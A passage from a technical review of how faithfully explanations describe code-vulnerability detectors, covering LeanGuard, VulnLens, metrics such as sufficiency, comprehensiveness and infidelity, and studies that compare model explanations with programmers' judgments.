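3. LeanGuard accepts an addition only if its text matches the source code, and never removes a high-confidence fact. It then pairs each dangerous operation with the protections that could cover it.
4. A translator writes the pairs as a Lean model. If Lean cannot prove that every operation has a protection, its verdict is "vulnerable".
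5. If the two verdicts differ, the language model gets one chance to reconsider.
6. A fixed table combines the verdicts, taking into account how good the evidence for each one is.

#### One verdict step by step

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with CVE-2021-3640, a use-after-free in the Linux kernel's Bluetooth code. The function `sco_sock_sendmsg` calls `sco_send_frame`, which can invalidate the object that `sk` points to, and then passes `sk` to `release_sock`. The language model answers "safe" because `release_sock` unlocks the object without freeing memory. That description of `release_sock` is correct, but the danger comes from the earlier call to `sco_send_frame`.

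The model also proposes removing the call to `release_sock` from the list of dangerous uses. LeanGuard keeps the call as a high-confidence fact and finds no protection between the two calls. Lean therefore cannot prove the use safe, and the final verdict is "vulnerable", which is correct.

A developer can trace this verdict to a specific unprotected use and see what the symbolic step did. The rules from SHAP values can't offer this, because they play no part in the model's verdicts. But Lean itself does little here. It receives an empty list of protections and confirms that the list contains none. The important decision came earlier, when LeanGuard treated `sco_send_frame` as a call that can invalidate `sk`.

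The corrected function raises the same issue. It still calls `sco_send_frame` and then `release_sock`, both with `sk`, but it copies the user's message before taking the lock. Zhao and colleagues report that this leaves nothing for Lean to check, so its verdict is "safe". They do not explain which step determines that the first call is now harmless. If the language model does, the proof does not show how.

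Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, describe this limit in general terms. An explanation from the symbolic part is faithful to the symbolic computation, but it does not show how the network produced its symbols. They also warn of reasoning shortcuts, in which a network learns the wrong meaning for a symbol but still produces the right answer. For example, a driving system that must stop for red lights and pedestrians may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights. Nobody notices the error until the same network controls an ambulance, which may cross a red light but must still stop for pedestrians.

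LeanGuard's comparison with the source code catches invented checks, but not every misinterpretation. A language model could cite a real line such as `if (len)` and wrongly treat it as a buffer size check.

#### When the proof checker loses

The final table can overrule Lean. These four rows are for use-after-free errors, and the grades describe the quality of the evidence.

| Lean's verdict (grade) | Language model's verdict (grade) | Final verdict |
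|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable (strong) | Safe (none) | Vulnerable |
| Safe, with nothing to check (none) | Vulnerable (strong) | Vulnerable |
| Vulnerable (noisy) | Safe (none) | Safe |
| Vulnerable (noisy) | Vulnerable (none) | Safe |

"Noisy" means that every unproved operation resembles a known harmless pattern. In the last row, both parts output "vulnerable", yet the final verdict is "safe". In the second row, the language model's output effectively determines the verdict alone, although Zhao and colleagues write in their summary that it never does. A developer therefore needs to know which row applied before treating Lean's result as the reason for a verdict.

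#### What the higher scores consist of

Zhao and colleagues tested LeanGuard on 801 functions, about half of them vulnerable. They always used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the language model, either alone or inside the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. Testing these three setups on five kinds of error gave 15 comparisons. In all 15, the F1 score, which weighs precision and recall equally, was higher with LeanGuard than without it. They repeated nine of the comparisons three times, and the improvement was statistically significant in six. For these nine, the main results show the best of the three runs.

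Readers can calculate from the published rates how many functions the scores are based on. Each cell gives the figure without LeanGuard, then with it.

| Type of error and system | Vulnerable functions found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double free, Claude Code | 11, 22 of 53 | 1, 6 | 0.34, 0.54 |
| Use-after-free, model alone | 21, 32 of 82 | 12, 14 | 0.37, 0.50 |
| Null pointer, model alone | 55, 68 of 76 | 38, 49 | 0.65, 0.70 |

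A double free occurs when a program releases the same memory twice, and a null-pointer error occurs when it uses a pointer that points to nothing. For double frees, LeanGuard found 11 more vulnerable functions and raised five more false alarms, so it classified six more functions correctly overall. For null-pointer errors, it found 13 more but raised 11 more false alarms, a net gain of only two.

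F1 makes the null-pointer result look better than this. As in the early-literal example, a system that always answers "vulnerable" does well on F1. It scores 0.65, 0.62 and 0.71 on the three types of error in the table, all higher than LeanGuard's. LeanGuard is still more accurate, at 66%, 65% and 59%, compared with 49%, 45% and 55% for that system.

The experiments support the division of labor better than they support the use of a proof assistant. When the language model had to write the Lean code itself, the share of use-after-free errors found with Claude Code fell from 57% to 28%. No experiment replaced Lean with an ordinary program that checks whether each operation has a protection, though a few lines of code might do equally well because the pairing happens before Lean runs.

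Zhao and colleagues call LeanGuard an exploratory prototype. Each type of error needs its own handwritten specification, and someone has to choose the type before the analysis begins.

### Asking the model for its reason

Zhao and colleagues ran the language model alone and inside both agents, three times in each setup. In all nine runs, it wrongly called `sco_sock_sendmsg` safe and gave essentially the same argument about the lock.

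The repetition shows that the reason is stable, but not that the verdict depended on it. On its own, the model found only 21 of the 82 use-after-free errors, so it tends to answer "safe" anyway. It may have reached that answer for some other reason and then produced an argument to fit it.

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) consider the explanations a model gives for its own answers highly plausible but question their faithfulness. A model has no separate record of how it reached an answer, and it generates the explanation by the same process as the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. People often find these explanations persuasive even when the answer is wrong, which makes the error harder to notice.

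#### VulnLens and explanations as input

*Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model's explanations to a separate detector. In its system, VulnLens, GPT-5.4 describes each C or C++ function from seven perspectives, such as data flow, memory access and object lifetime. GPT-5.4 isn't given the correct label and is instructed not to give a verdict. The detector then learns to classify functions from the code and the seven descriptions. The descriptions are therefore evidence the detector uses, not an explanation of the detector's own reasoning.

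They trained the detector on 1,000 functions and tested it on 526, of which 266 were vulnerable. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VulnLens | 75.5 | 72.8 | 82.3 | 77.2 |
| Trained on code only | 67.9 | 66.4 | 73.7 | 69.9 |
| Explanations withheld during testing | 71.3 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 67.1 |
| Trained with other functions' explanations | 62.0 | 59.8 | 75.6 | 66.8 |

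Withholding the explanations from the trained detector lowers its F1 from 77.2% to 67.1%. Trad and colleagues interpret this drop as a measure of how much the detector relies on the explanations, not of how much they help. The detector was trained only on code paired with explanations, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input.

A detector can rely on an input without benefiting from it. Suppose, as an extreme case, that it receives the code and an exact copy of it, and learns to read only the copy. Removing the copy would ruin its predictions, although the copy gave it no new information. To measure the benefit of explanations, one has to compare the full system with a detector trained on code alone, which had the chance to learn to use the code fully. By this comparison, the explanations raise F1 by 7.3 percentage points.

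The other columns complicate even the reliance result. Without the explanations, accuracy falls by only 4.2 points and remains higher than that of the detector trained on code alone, while precision rises. The detector flags roughly 190 functions as vulnerable instead of 300, which lowers F1 sharply. A different decision threshold might recover some of the loss.

Because these tests remove or replace all seven explanations at once, they show that the detector uses the explanations in general, but not which one affected a particular verdict. There is also no test of a detector trained on the explanations alone. Such a detector might do well by recognizing phrases like "no visible check", which come close to a verdict even though GPT-5.4 has instructions not to give one.

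The accuracy of the explanations had little effect on VulnLens's F1 score. Two reviewers judged 98% and 99.5% of a sample of GPT-5.4's explanations fully correct, compared with 58% and 66% for a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Yet VulnLens reached an F1 of 76.4% with the smaller model's explanations, less than one point below its score with GPT-5.4's. The detector may have ignored the mistakes, as Trad and colleagues suggest, or it may depend on features of the text that remain when the details are wrong.

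They also gave GPT-5.4 its own explanations and asked it for the verdict directly. It then found about 106 of the 266 vulnerable functions, compared with 121 from the code alone, and its F1 fell from 59.2% to 53.8%. The smaller model's F1 fell from 58.0% to 48.0%. These results support Herrewijnen and colleagues' point that explaining can change the answer, at least when the explanation comes first. The experiment does not test whether a reason given after a verdict is faithful, because these explanations describe the code rather than justify a verdict.

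#### The dispute over testing stated reasons

Researchers often test a stated reason as they would a highlighted fragment, by editing the code it refers to. If a model gives a call to `strcpy` as its reason for answering "insecure", a researcher could replace the call with a safe one and ask again. Herrewijnen and colleagues think such tests are unsuitable for language models. The same input can produce different answers across runs, and even deleting a comma can change an answer. A model may also rely on what it learned in training instead of the input. For example, it might associate a well-known kernel function with a published vulnerability, whatever the suspicious line contains.

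With better controls, the test is still usable despite the first two problems. Suppose a model answers "insecure" in 18 of 20 runs on the original code, in 17 of 20 after a harmless change in spacing, and in 6 of 20 after `strcpy` is replaced. Randomness and sensitivity to small changes would then be unlikely to explain the drop. If the model still answered "insecure" in 18 runs after `strcpy` was replaced, its stated reason would be doubtful.

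The objection about training knowledge is a less convincing argument against the test. If a model recognizes a famous function but claims that its answer depends on `strcpy`, the claim is false, and an unchanged answer after the edit correctly indicates this. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves say that such a result can count as evidence of an unfaithful explanation. Unnatural edited inputs are a more serious problem, but they affect all removal tests.

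Herrewijnen and colleagues propose also judging explanations by whether they help people make decisions, and treating them as arguments for people to evaluate. They add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems too strict for code, because a developer can often check an argument against the program without knowing whether the model relied on it.

In one VulnLens example, GPT-5.4 answered "non-vulnerable" when given only the code of a QEMU function. In its description of memory access, however, it wrote that no visible check keeps the index `s->reg` within the array `edid_blob`. The programmers who fixed the vulnerability added such a check. A developer could have confirmed that the check was missing by reading the function, whether or not the VulnLens detector used that statement. But checking that a statement is true is not enough by itself, because a true statement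 can support the wrong verdict, as the argument that `release_sock` frees no memory does.

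## Testing an explanation against the model's behaviour

A stated reason can be true of a program even if it didn't influence the model's verdict, and the same problem can affect a highlighted fragment or a rule. Several faithfulness metrics measure how the model responds to changes in the input, but they can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, and all of them are awkward to apply to code.

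### Keeping the cited code and removing it

Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for its original prediction on the input $x$, and let $R$ be the code that an explanation cites. If $x^{R}$ is the input with only the cited code left, and $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without it, two common measures are

$$\text{sufficiency}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{R}),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

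*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) credits sufficiency and comprehensiveness to DeYoung and colleagues, who introduced them in 2020 for models that read ordinary text. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low value is good. It means that the cited code alone keeps the model's score close to its original level. For comprehensiveness, a high value is good, because the model's score falls when the cited code is missing.

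Here is an invented example. A detector labels this C function "insecure" with a score of 0.90:

```c
void join(char *a, char *b) {
    char buf[16];       // buffer
    strcpy(buf, a);     // copy
    strcat(buf, b);     // append
    puts(buf);
}
```

Both `strcpy` and `strcat` write into the buffer without checking whether the text fits. In the invented scores below, the two calls are interchangeable, and the signature and the call to `puts` always stay in place.

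| Cited code | Score with only this code | Score without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| buffer | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| copy | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| copy, buffer | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| copy, append | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| all three | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.85 |

Of the explanations with two parts, "copy, buffer" has the better sufficiency score and "copy, append" the better comprehensiveness score. A small buffer makes a single unsafe call look much worse, so keeping the copy and the buffer preserves almost the whole score. If those two are removed, the call to `strcat` remains and the verdict is still "insecure" at a threshold of 0.5. The score falls to 0.10 only when both calls are removed. Among single parts, the copy does better on sufficiency and the buffer on comprehensiveness.

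An explanation that highlights everything, as in the last row, gets the best possible result on both measures, so a fair comparison needs explanations of equal length. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also averaged the scores over several lengths, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%.

### Rankings, sums and guesses

Deletion and insertion curves test a ranking of the parts instead of a fixed set. Let $S_k$ be the $k$ highest-ranked of $d$ parts. The tester removes the parts in ranked order, or adds them in that order to an input that has none, and averages the scores along the way:

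$$\text{deletion}=\frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d}s(x^{\setminus S_k}),\qquad \text{insertion}=\frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d}s(x^{S_k}).$$

A good ranking puts the important parts first, so the deletion average should be low and the insertion average high. Two rankings for `join` give these results:

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Average | Scores during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy, append, buffer | 0.90, 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.05, 0.55, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.525 |
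| copy, buffer, append | 0.90, 0.85, 0.55, 0.05 | 0.588 | 0.05, 0.55, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.588 |

The two curves give conflicting results, as the two scores did. Both curves come from image recognition, where a tester can overwrite small squares of a picture with random pixels or restore pixels onto a blurred copy, but there is no obvious way to blur a C function.

Infidelity tests whether the numbers in an explanation predict how much the score will change. Let $\phi$ be the list of values that the explanation gives to the parts, and let $I$ be a list with a 1 for each part that the tester removes and a 0 for each part that stays. Then

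$$\text{infidelity}(\phi)=E_I\Big[\big(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

The term $\phi^{\top}I$ adds up the values of the removed parts, and the square bracket is the actual fall in the score. Infidelity is the average squared difference between them, so lower is better.

An explanation's infidelity depends heavily on which removals the tester tries. One explanation of `join` scores each part by the drop caused by removing it alone, which is 0.05 for each call and 0.30 for the buffer. Another uses Shapley values, which are 0.32 for each call and 0.22 for the buffer. If the tester removes one part at a time, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.050 and the single drops have an infidelity of zero, but only because the test repeats the calculation that produced them. If the tester removes two parts at a time, the infidelity is 0.163 for the single drops and 0.032 for the Shapley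 values.

Researchers can also test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do with new inputs, a property called simulatability. The gain is the share of correct guesses with explanations minus the share without them. If a developer guesses the detector's verdict on 12 of 20 new functions, and another with the same experience guesses 17 after studying explanations of earlier verdicts, the gain is 0.25. The new functions should be shown without highlights, because a highlighted `strcpy` largely reveals the verdict.

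This test can expose a faulty explanation that looks fine on a single function. A developer who has only seen `strcpy` highlighted in `join` would probably expect the model's verdict to change once that call is removed, and would be wrong. But a poor result may also mean that the explanation was accurate but hard to read. Herrewijnen and colleagues leave simulatability out of their discussion because they regard it as rooted in both faithfulness and plausibility. If the explanation is a symbolic rule, a program can make the predictions instead of a person, and their accuracy is the rule's fidelity.

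### Broken syntax, new names and spare clues

Removing `char buf[16];` from `join` leaves a program that does not compile, just as removing the declaration of `max` from `set_name` does, so the missing buffer may not be the only reason for the score of 0.60. Every measure that deletes code has this problem, and irregular input affects some models more than others.

*What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) tested how well three GPT models understood short pieces of code containing changes that a human reader would not notice, such as hidden control characters and letters swapped for lookalikes. All three models always answered correctly when the code was unchanged. The two versions of GPT-3.5 got steadily worse as the changes accumulated. In most cases, GPT-4o gave almost no correct answers once there was any change, perhaps because of extra checks on its input. These models are old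 now, and newer ones may be less fragile. But if a model reacted as strongly to missing code, any explanation would look faithful on comprehensiveness, because deleting any code would change the answer.

A simple control is to delete random code of the same length as the cited code, many times, and subtract the average drop in the model's score from the drop caused by deleting the cited code. If deleting the cited lines lowers the score by 0.70 and deleting random lines lowers it by 0.60, the cited lines affect the score little more than random ones do.

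Renaming identifiers avoids the syntax problem. If every `buf` becomes `v1`, the program still compiles and behaves the same, and the only thing missing is whatever the model learned from the name. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) renamed variables, methods and classes to test how robustly language models detect vulnerabilities. It used detection tests on 22 models to choose one whose explanations would be worth studying, on the grounds that a model that detects well probably reasons well. This is a reasonable way to choose a model, but it doesn't test whether the explanations are faithful, since a model can be right for reasons its explanation leaves out.

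If renaming an identifier changes the model's verdict, the model depends on that name, so an explanation that cites the name is probably right and one that cites only the program's logic is incomplete. The changed verdict is therefore useful evidence about an explanation, although it is sometimes treated as a defect of the test because the program means the same as before. The technique has a narrow range because some names, such as `strcpy`, belong to the standard library and can't be changed without breaking the program.

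Redundant clues, such as the two unsafe calls in `join`, are harder to test. Removing the call to `strcpy` lowers the score by only 0.05, although that call alone is enough for the verdict. Testing pairs of statements would reveal this, but a function with 20 statements has 190 pairs, and testing pairs may not be enough if three or more clues are redundant.

Like the tests, highlights of single tokens cannot show that two parts of a text work together. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore distinguishes them from highlights that link pairs of tokens or spans.

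### Inputs the model never saw in training

Almost every test in this section runs the model on a program that nobody would write, so the score reflects both the missing information and how unusual the input is. An unusual input can make an explanation look worse if the model misclassifies a good fragment because of it, or better if the model tends to output "insecure" for any unusual code. Scoring the input with all the parts removed is an easy way to check for the second problem. For `join`, that score is 0.05, so the fragments' scores do not come from a general tendency to label incomplete code insecure.

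One remedy is to retrain the model on incomplete inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar. In a procedure called ROAR, the tester removes the highest-ranked features from all the training and test data, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy drops. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their comparison because it changes the model itself. This is a serious drawback for code. If a detector relies on `memcpy` and the tester removes `memcpy` everywhere, the new model may learn to rely on `strcpy`. Its accuracy then hardly changes, and a correct explanation of the original detector fails the test.

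Training a model once with randomly missing tokens, as for greedy rationalization, takes less compute but replaces the model under study. The retraining check for WheaCha keeps the original model and tests only whether its explanations still hold after retraining. This seems the better use of retraining, although it needs access to the training data.

An explanation can be tested without changing the model by editing the program in ways that preserve its syntax. Replacing `strcpy(buf, a)` with a call that limits the number of characters removes the clue and still leaves an ordinary program. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) uses a library called NatGen to insert dead code, which never runs, at random places in a half-written function. NatGen works on the syntax tree, so the result still parses. The paper uses these insertions to test how robust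 code generators are, but dead code would also make a good control for testing explanations. If harmless insertions move a detector's score by 0.20, a drop of 0.25 after replacing the cited line is weak evidence that the score depended on that line in particular.

Another test is to insert something that changes the model's prediction and check whether the explanation mentions it. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) does this with words. A code version could add a block that never runs but contains a `strcpy` call. If the verdict flips from "secure" to "insecure", the explanation should mention the block. The paper notes that the inserted words may only have shifted the model's focus to another part of the input, though it assumes that an explanation should mention them anyway. In code, a long insertion may also change the verdict by pushing the end of the function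 past the model's input limit, so that the model no longer receives those lines.

A program with valid syntax can still be unfamiliar to the model. For example, few programmers write blocks that can never run, and a detector may have learned to treat such code as suspicious.

### Criteria that conflict

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each give the best score to a different explanation of the same prediction, so the reversals in `join` do not depend on carefully chosen numbers. Their example has four features and a full score of 20. Adding a feature never lowers the score, so the conflict does not require unusual model behaviour. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the cited features are the two with the highest values.

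| Values given to the four features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that all the measures share one idea of faithfulness, that an explanation should make an accurate claim about the model's behavior. In their view, the measures conflict because a highlighted set of features can mean either "the prediction depends on this" or "this is enough for the prediction". They reject the readings that researchers hold rival ideas of faithfulness or that the measures are imperfect attempts at measuring one quantity. Researchers have to choose a measure based on what people will use the explanation for.

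For `join`, comprehensiveness is the right measure for a developer who wants to repair the function, because the developer needs to know what the verdict depends on. A developer given the explanation with the best sufficiency score might replace `strcpy` and enlarge the buffer, but the detector would still label the function "insecure" because of `strcat`. Sufficiency is the better measure for someone who wants to know which small pieces of code trigger the detector.

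Their main case study concerns the letters that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. A missed payment adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a letter with two reasons names the missed payment and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the combined factors would have lowered the score by 4. Shapley values would give the same kind of misleading list for a detector that reacts only to an unsafe copy together with a small buffer.

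Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that single removals should replace Shapley values. If either of two factors is enough to raise the score, removing only one leaves the score unchanged and neither gets any credit, as happens with the two calls in `join`. Shanklin and colleagues do argue that the comparison point should be close to the standard for approval, because the letter has to explain why this applicant fell short. For a vulnerability detector, the natural counterpart is the repaired function. Unlike an empty or masked function, it is a real program and differs from the vulnerable one in only a line or two.

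The proof shows that such reversals are possible but doesn't establish how often they occur. There is some evidence about how much explainers, as opposed to measures, disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, none of which they describe as involving code. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For `join`, the single drops rank the buffer first and the Shapley values rank it last, and both rankings are correct because they measure different things. Two explainers can therefore disagree without either being wrong, and their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right if both rely on the same unnatural inputs.

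### Removal tests on large language models

Herrewijnen and colleagues object to removal tests partly because of randomness and sensitivity to tiny changes, which repeated runs and harmless control edits can handle. They also object that the tests assume each part of the input contributes independently, which is clearly false for `join`. This second objection is sound for measures that add up the effects of single parts, such as infidelity with values from single removals. It applies less to comprehensiveness, which removes all the cited code at once and so captures the joint effect of the two calls.

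A language model given a function with a line missing may also reply that the code is incomplete instead of giving a verdict. In an invented example, a model answers "insecure" in 18 of 20 runs on the original function. After the cited line is removed, it answers "insecure" in eight runs and "secure" in two, and in the other ten it replies that the code is incomplete. If the tester counts those ten replies as changed verdicts, the share of "insecure" falls from 0.90 to 0.40, and comprehensiveness is 0.50. If the tester leaves them out, the share is eight of ten, and comprehensiveness is 0.10. The same runs can therefore support or undermine the explanation, depending on how the tester treats these replies, which a paper might not report.

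Replacing the line avoids most of these complaints but raises another problem, which Herrewijnen and colleagues mention. Models may respond to patterns in edits written by a language model, for example by favouring their own text. If a model writes the safe replacement for `strcpy` and then classifies the result, it may output "secure" partly because the new line resembles its own code. Taking the replacement from a programmer's actual repair would be a sensible safeguard.

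These are good reasons to report refusals and choose edits carefully, but they do not show that removal tests are useless for language models. In the invented example, the ten runs that produced a verdict still suggest that the cited line mattered little.

### The question behind a score

The tokens a model generates become part of its input, so Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that attribution scores have no fixed meaning until someone specifies the model score to explain, what to hold fixed, the output, how the model generates it, and which parts of the input may receive credit.

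Nguyen used Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, to test how much these choices matter on 120 general-knowledge questions. When every earlier token could receive credit, 29% went to the model's own generated tokens, 25% to the question, 10% to the system prompt, and 36% to markers that structure the chat. When Nguyen held the generated tokens fixed and gave credit only to the prompt, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63 and shared about half of their top five tokens. Even explaining a token's probability instead of its log probability changed the ranking, with a correlation of 0.47 between the two versions.

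If a prompt asks for a fast C function to store a user name, the model might write `char buf[16];` and later call `strcpy`. An explanation of that call that can cite either the prompt or the generated code will probably point to the declaration of `buf`, because the declaration makes a copying call likely. An explanation restricted to the prompt might point to the word "fast". Both can be right, but only the second helps a developer who wants to reword the prompt. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from the first explanation that the prompt hardly mattered.

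CodeQ searches the prompt and the generated code together, so its categories describe what helps the model predict the next token. Khati and colleagues also use these categories to discuss how a model responds to different prompts, but that requires searching the prompt alone.

According to Nguyen, a test should change only the parts that could receive credit, hold the rest fixed, and rescore the original output. FeatureSHAP lets the model write a new program after each deletion and compares it with the original. This is legitimate, but it measures how different the new program is, not how much less likely the original has become. A deletion can make the original program half as likely without changing the program the model writes.

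A score still carries some information without a stated question, since a correlation of 0.63 is far from zero. Either version may be enough for someone who only wants a rough idea of which prompt words to look at. The difference between them matters most when the score is supposed to justify a particular fix.

Nguyen also found that an explanation can miss a mathematical guarantee and still do well in tests of behavior. The values from Integrated Gradients should add up to the total change in the model's score, but with OLMoE, which sends each token through a selection of specialized subnetworks, the sum was often far off. The median error was 47% of the change with 200 calculation steps, and still 17% when Nguyen held the selection of subnetworks fixed. Even so, rankings based on these values beat random ones for 91% of the tokens in the deletion test and 78% in the insertion test. The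 size of the error was only weakly related to how well the rankings did.

### Recent comparisons on code models

Comparisons of explainers on code models from the past two years mostly measure a proxy for faithfulness. Pintore and colleagues add up the scores of the tokens in each line and measure how much the highest-scoring lines overlap with the truly vulnerable ones. As mentioned earlier, the overlap was poor for attention, Integrated Gradients and AttnLRP (which passes relevance back through the network layer by layer). They concluded that harmless lines bias the detectors' predictions.

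However, the overlap could be poor either because the detector relies on the wrong lines or because the explainer misidentifies the lines the detector relies on. The agreement of three rather different explainers makes the first cause more likely, but a removal test would decide between the two causes. Adding up token scores also favors long lines, so a line of twenty tokens scoring 0.01 each outranks a line of five tokens scoring 0.03 each.

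In earlier work on detectors that read code as a graph, *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* (2024) checks whether an explanation covers the statements that programmers changed in the repair, but notes that this cannot show how much the explanation influenced the detector. It therefore adds a measure, the probability of necessity, based on whether the detector's verdict would change without the cited part of the graph. *Coca* (2024) describes two kinds of explanation for such detectors: a part of the graph that is enough for the verdict, and a part whose removal changes it. Deleting nodes from a graph causes no syntax error, but the remaining graph may not correspond to any real program, so the problem of unfamiliar inputs remains.

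The noise test described earlier compares FeatureSHAP directly with other explainers. For code generation, Vitale and colleagues classify its advantage over random shares as large for all four models. With nonsensical sentences, the number of usable prompts was 395 for the Qwen model with seven billion parameters, 341 for the largest, 245 for the smallest and 127 for GPT-4.1-nano. Because the sets of prompts differed between models, the results can be used to compare explainers on the same prompts, but not to tell whether FeatureSHAP works better for one model than for another.

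Khati and colleagues rely on experiments by Vafa and colleagues for the claim that rationales are more faithful than gradients or attention. Those experiments used models of natural language, so nobody has yet established the claim for code.

The table compares the main methods on four tests. "By design" means that a method only returns code that meets the condition, so passing the test is not additional evidence in its favour. "Untested" means that there seem to be no published results for code models. The table omits ASTrust and doCode because neither identifies the code that a particular prediction depends on.

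| Method | Cited code alone keeps the prediction | Removing or replacing it changes the prediction | Check for unfamiliar inputs | Predicts the model's output on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationales | By design, for the fine-tuned model | Untested | Passed on artificial sequences, untested on code | Untested |
| CodeQ's categories | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| FeatureSHAP | Untested | Partly passed: irrelevant text gets little credit | Untested | Untested |
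| Sivand | By design | Failed: the prediction almost never changed | Unclear: same fragment after retraining for 38–46% of programs | Untested |
| WheaCha | By design | By design | Passed: same fragment after retraining for 92.5–97.3% of programs | Untested |
| Counterfactual edits | Untested | By design, for the edit shown | Untested, though the edits aim to look natural | Untested |
| Rules from SHAP values | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
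| Reasons a language model states | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

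## Comparing explanations with human reasoning and use

Removal tests compare an explanation with the model, without involving people. Studies with people measure whether an explanation identifies the same code that people would, whether they like it, or whether it helps them make better judgments. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. If a detector relies on an irrelevant feature of the code, for example, an accurate explanation should look wrong to a programmer, who may dislike it but still learn not to trust the detector.

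### The CodeQ survey

Khati and colleagues approached 86 people with experience in machine learning and software engineering and kept 37 valid responses, from 22 students and 15 researchers. Each participant saw ten model outputs (five Python completions and five Java unit tests), eight of which were wrong. Participants marked the tokens they thought were responsible for selected parts of the outputs and judged whether each output was correct. They then saw CodeQ's charts for the same examples and rated the rationales.

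The tokens that participants marked had little in common with CodeQ's. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.074 for completions and 0.306 for tests, and Khati and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning differs substantially from that of developers. Jaccard similarity divides the number of items that two sets share by the number of items in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

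The function `longest` from the section on greedy search shows how this works:

```python
def longest(words):
    best = ""
    for w in words:
        if len(w) > len(best):
            best = w
    return
```

The greedy rationale for predicting `best` after `return` consisted of `longest`, the first `best` and `return`. Suppose a developer instead cites `return` and the assignment `best = w`. The two sets share one of six tokens, so the similarity is $1/6\approx0.17$. Comparing words regardless of position makes `best` a match too and raises the similarity to $2/5=0.40$.

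Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what random choices would score. The function has 34 tokens, and a random set of three would have an average similarity of 0.06 to a random set of four. This chance level depends heavily on the size of the sets relative to the prompt. Two random sets of ten tokens from a 300-token prompt would score about 0.02, while two sets of 20 from a 50-token prompt would score about 0.25.

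Khati and colleagues give no chance level, so 0.074 could be several times better than chance or no better. The higher score for tests is just as hard to interpret. CodeQ divides the Java context into five regions: the class, the focal method, constructors, other method signatures and fields. It is unclear from the paper whether the comparison used regions or tokens. If it used regions, two people who each picked two of the five at random would score 0.30 on average, almost exactly the reported figure.

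### What low overlap can mean

Even chance-level overlap would not show that the model reasons differently from people, because the rationale may describe the model poorly. It comes from a fine-tuned copy of the model and a greedy search that doesn't test whether what it selects is necessary.

People may also highlight whole units of code, while the method selects individual tokens. If a developer highlights a loop of 20 tokens and the rationale consists of five tokens inside it, the similarity is only 0.25, although both point to the same loop. Khati and colleagues argue that developers think in larger units than tokens, which is why CodeQ groups tokens into categories. Comparing statements or categories would be fairer, with a chance level for each.

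The wrong outputs make the comparison even harder. A developer can usually say which code should have led to the right answer, but can only guess why the model gave a wrong one. Good reasons seldom lead to a wrong answer, so an accurate explanation of an error may well cite tokens that no developer would choose. Scoring right and wrong outputs separately would show whether this happened, but only two outputs were right, which is too few for a firm comparison.

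After seeing the rationales, 53.6% of participants agreed with those for completions and 62% with those for tests. Many therefore accepted explanations that had little in common with their own. Their agreement could mean that they recognized something they had missed, or only that they found the charts reasonable.

### Where programmers look

Other researchers have compared explanations with where programmers look. An eye tracker records fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. More and longer fixations on a piece of code indicate that the programmer is giving it more attention.

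*Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (Li, McMillan and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the tokens programmers look at most are also the ones that most influence models' summaries of code. It uses eye-tracking recordings of 27 programmers who read Java methods and summarized them in English. Six models, including GPT-4 and Code Llama, summarized 68 of these methods, and the researchers used SHAP values to measure the influence of each token. For any pairing of a gaze measure with a model, at most 22% of the methods showed a statistically significant correlation, and some of those were negative. For pairs of models, 85% did, so the models resembled each other far more than they resembled the programmers.

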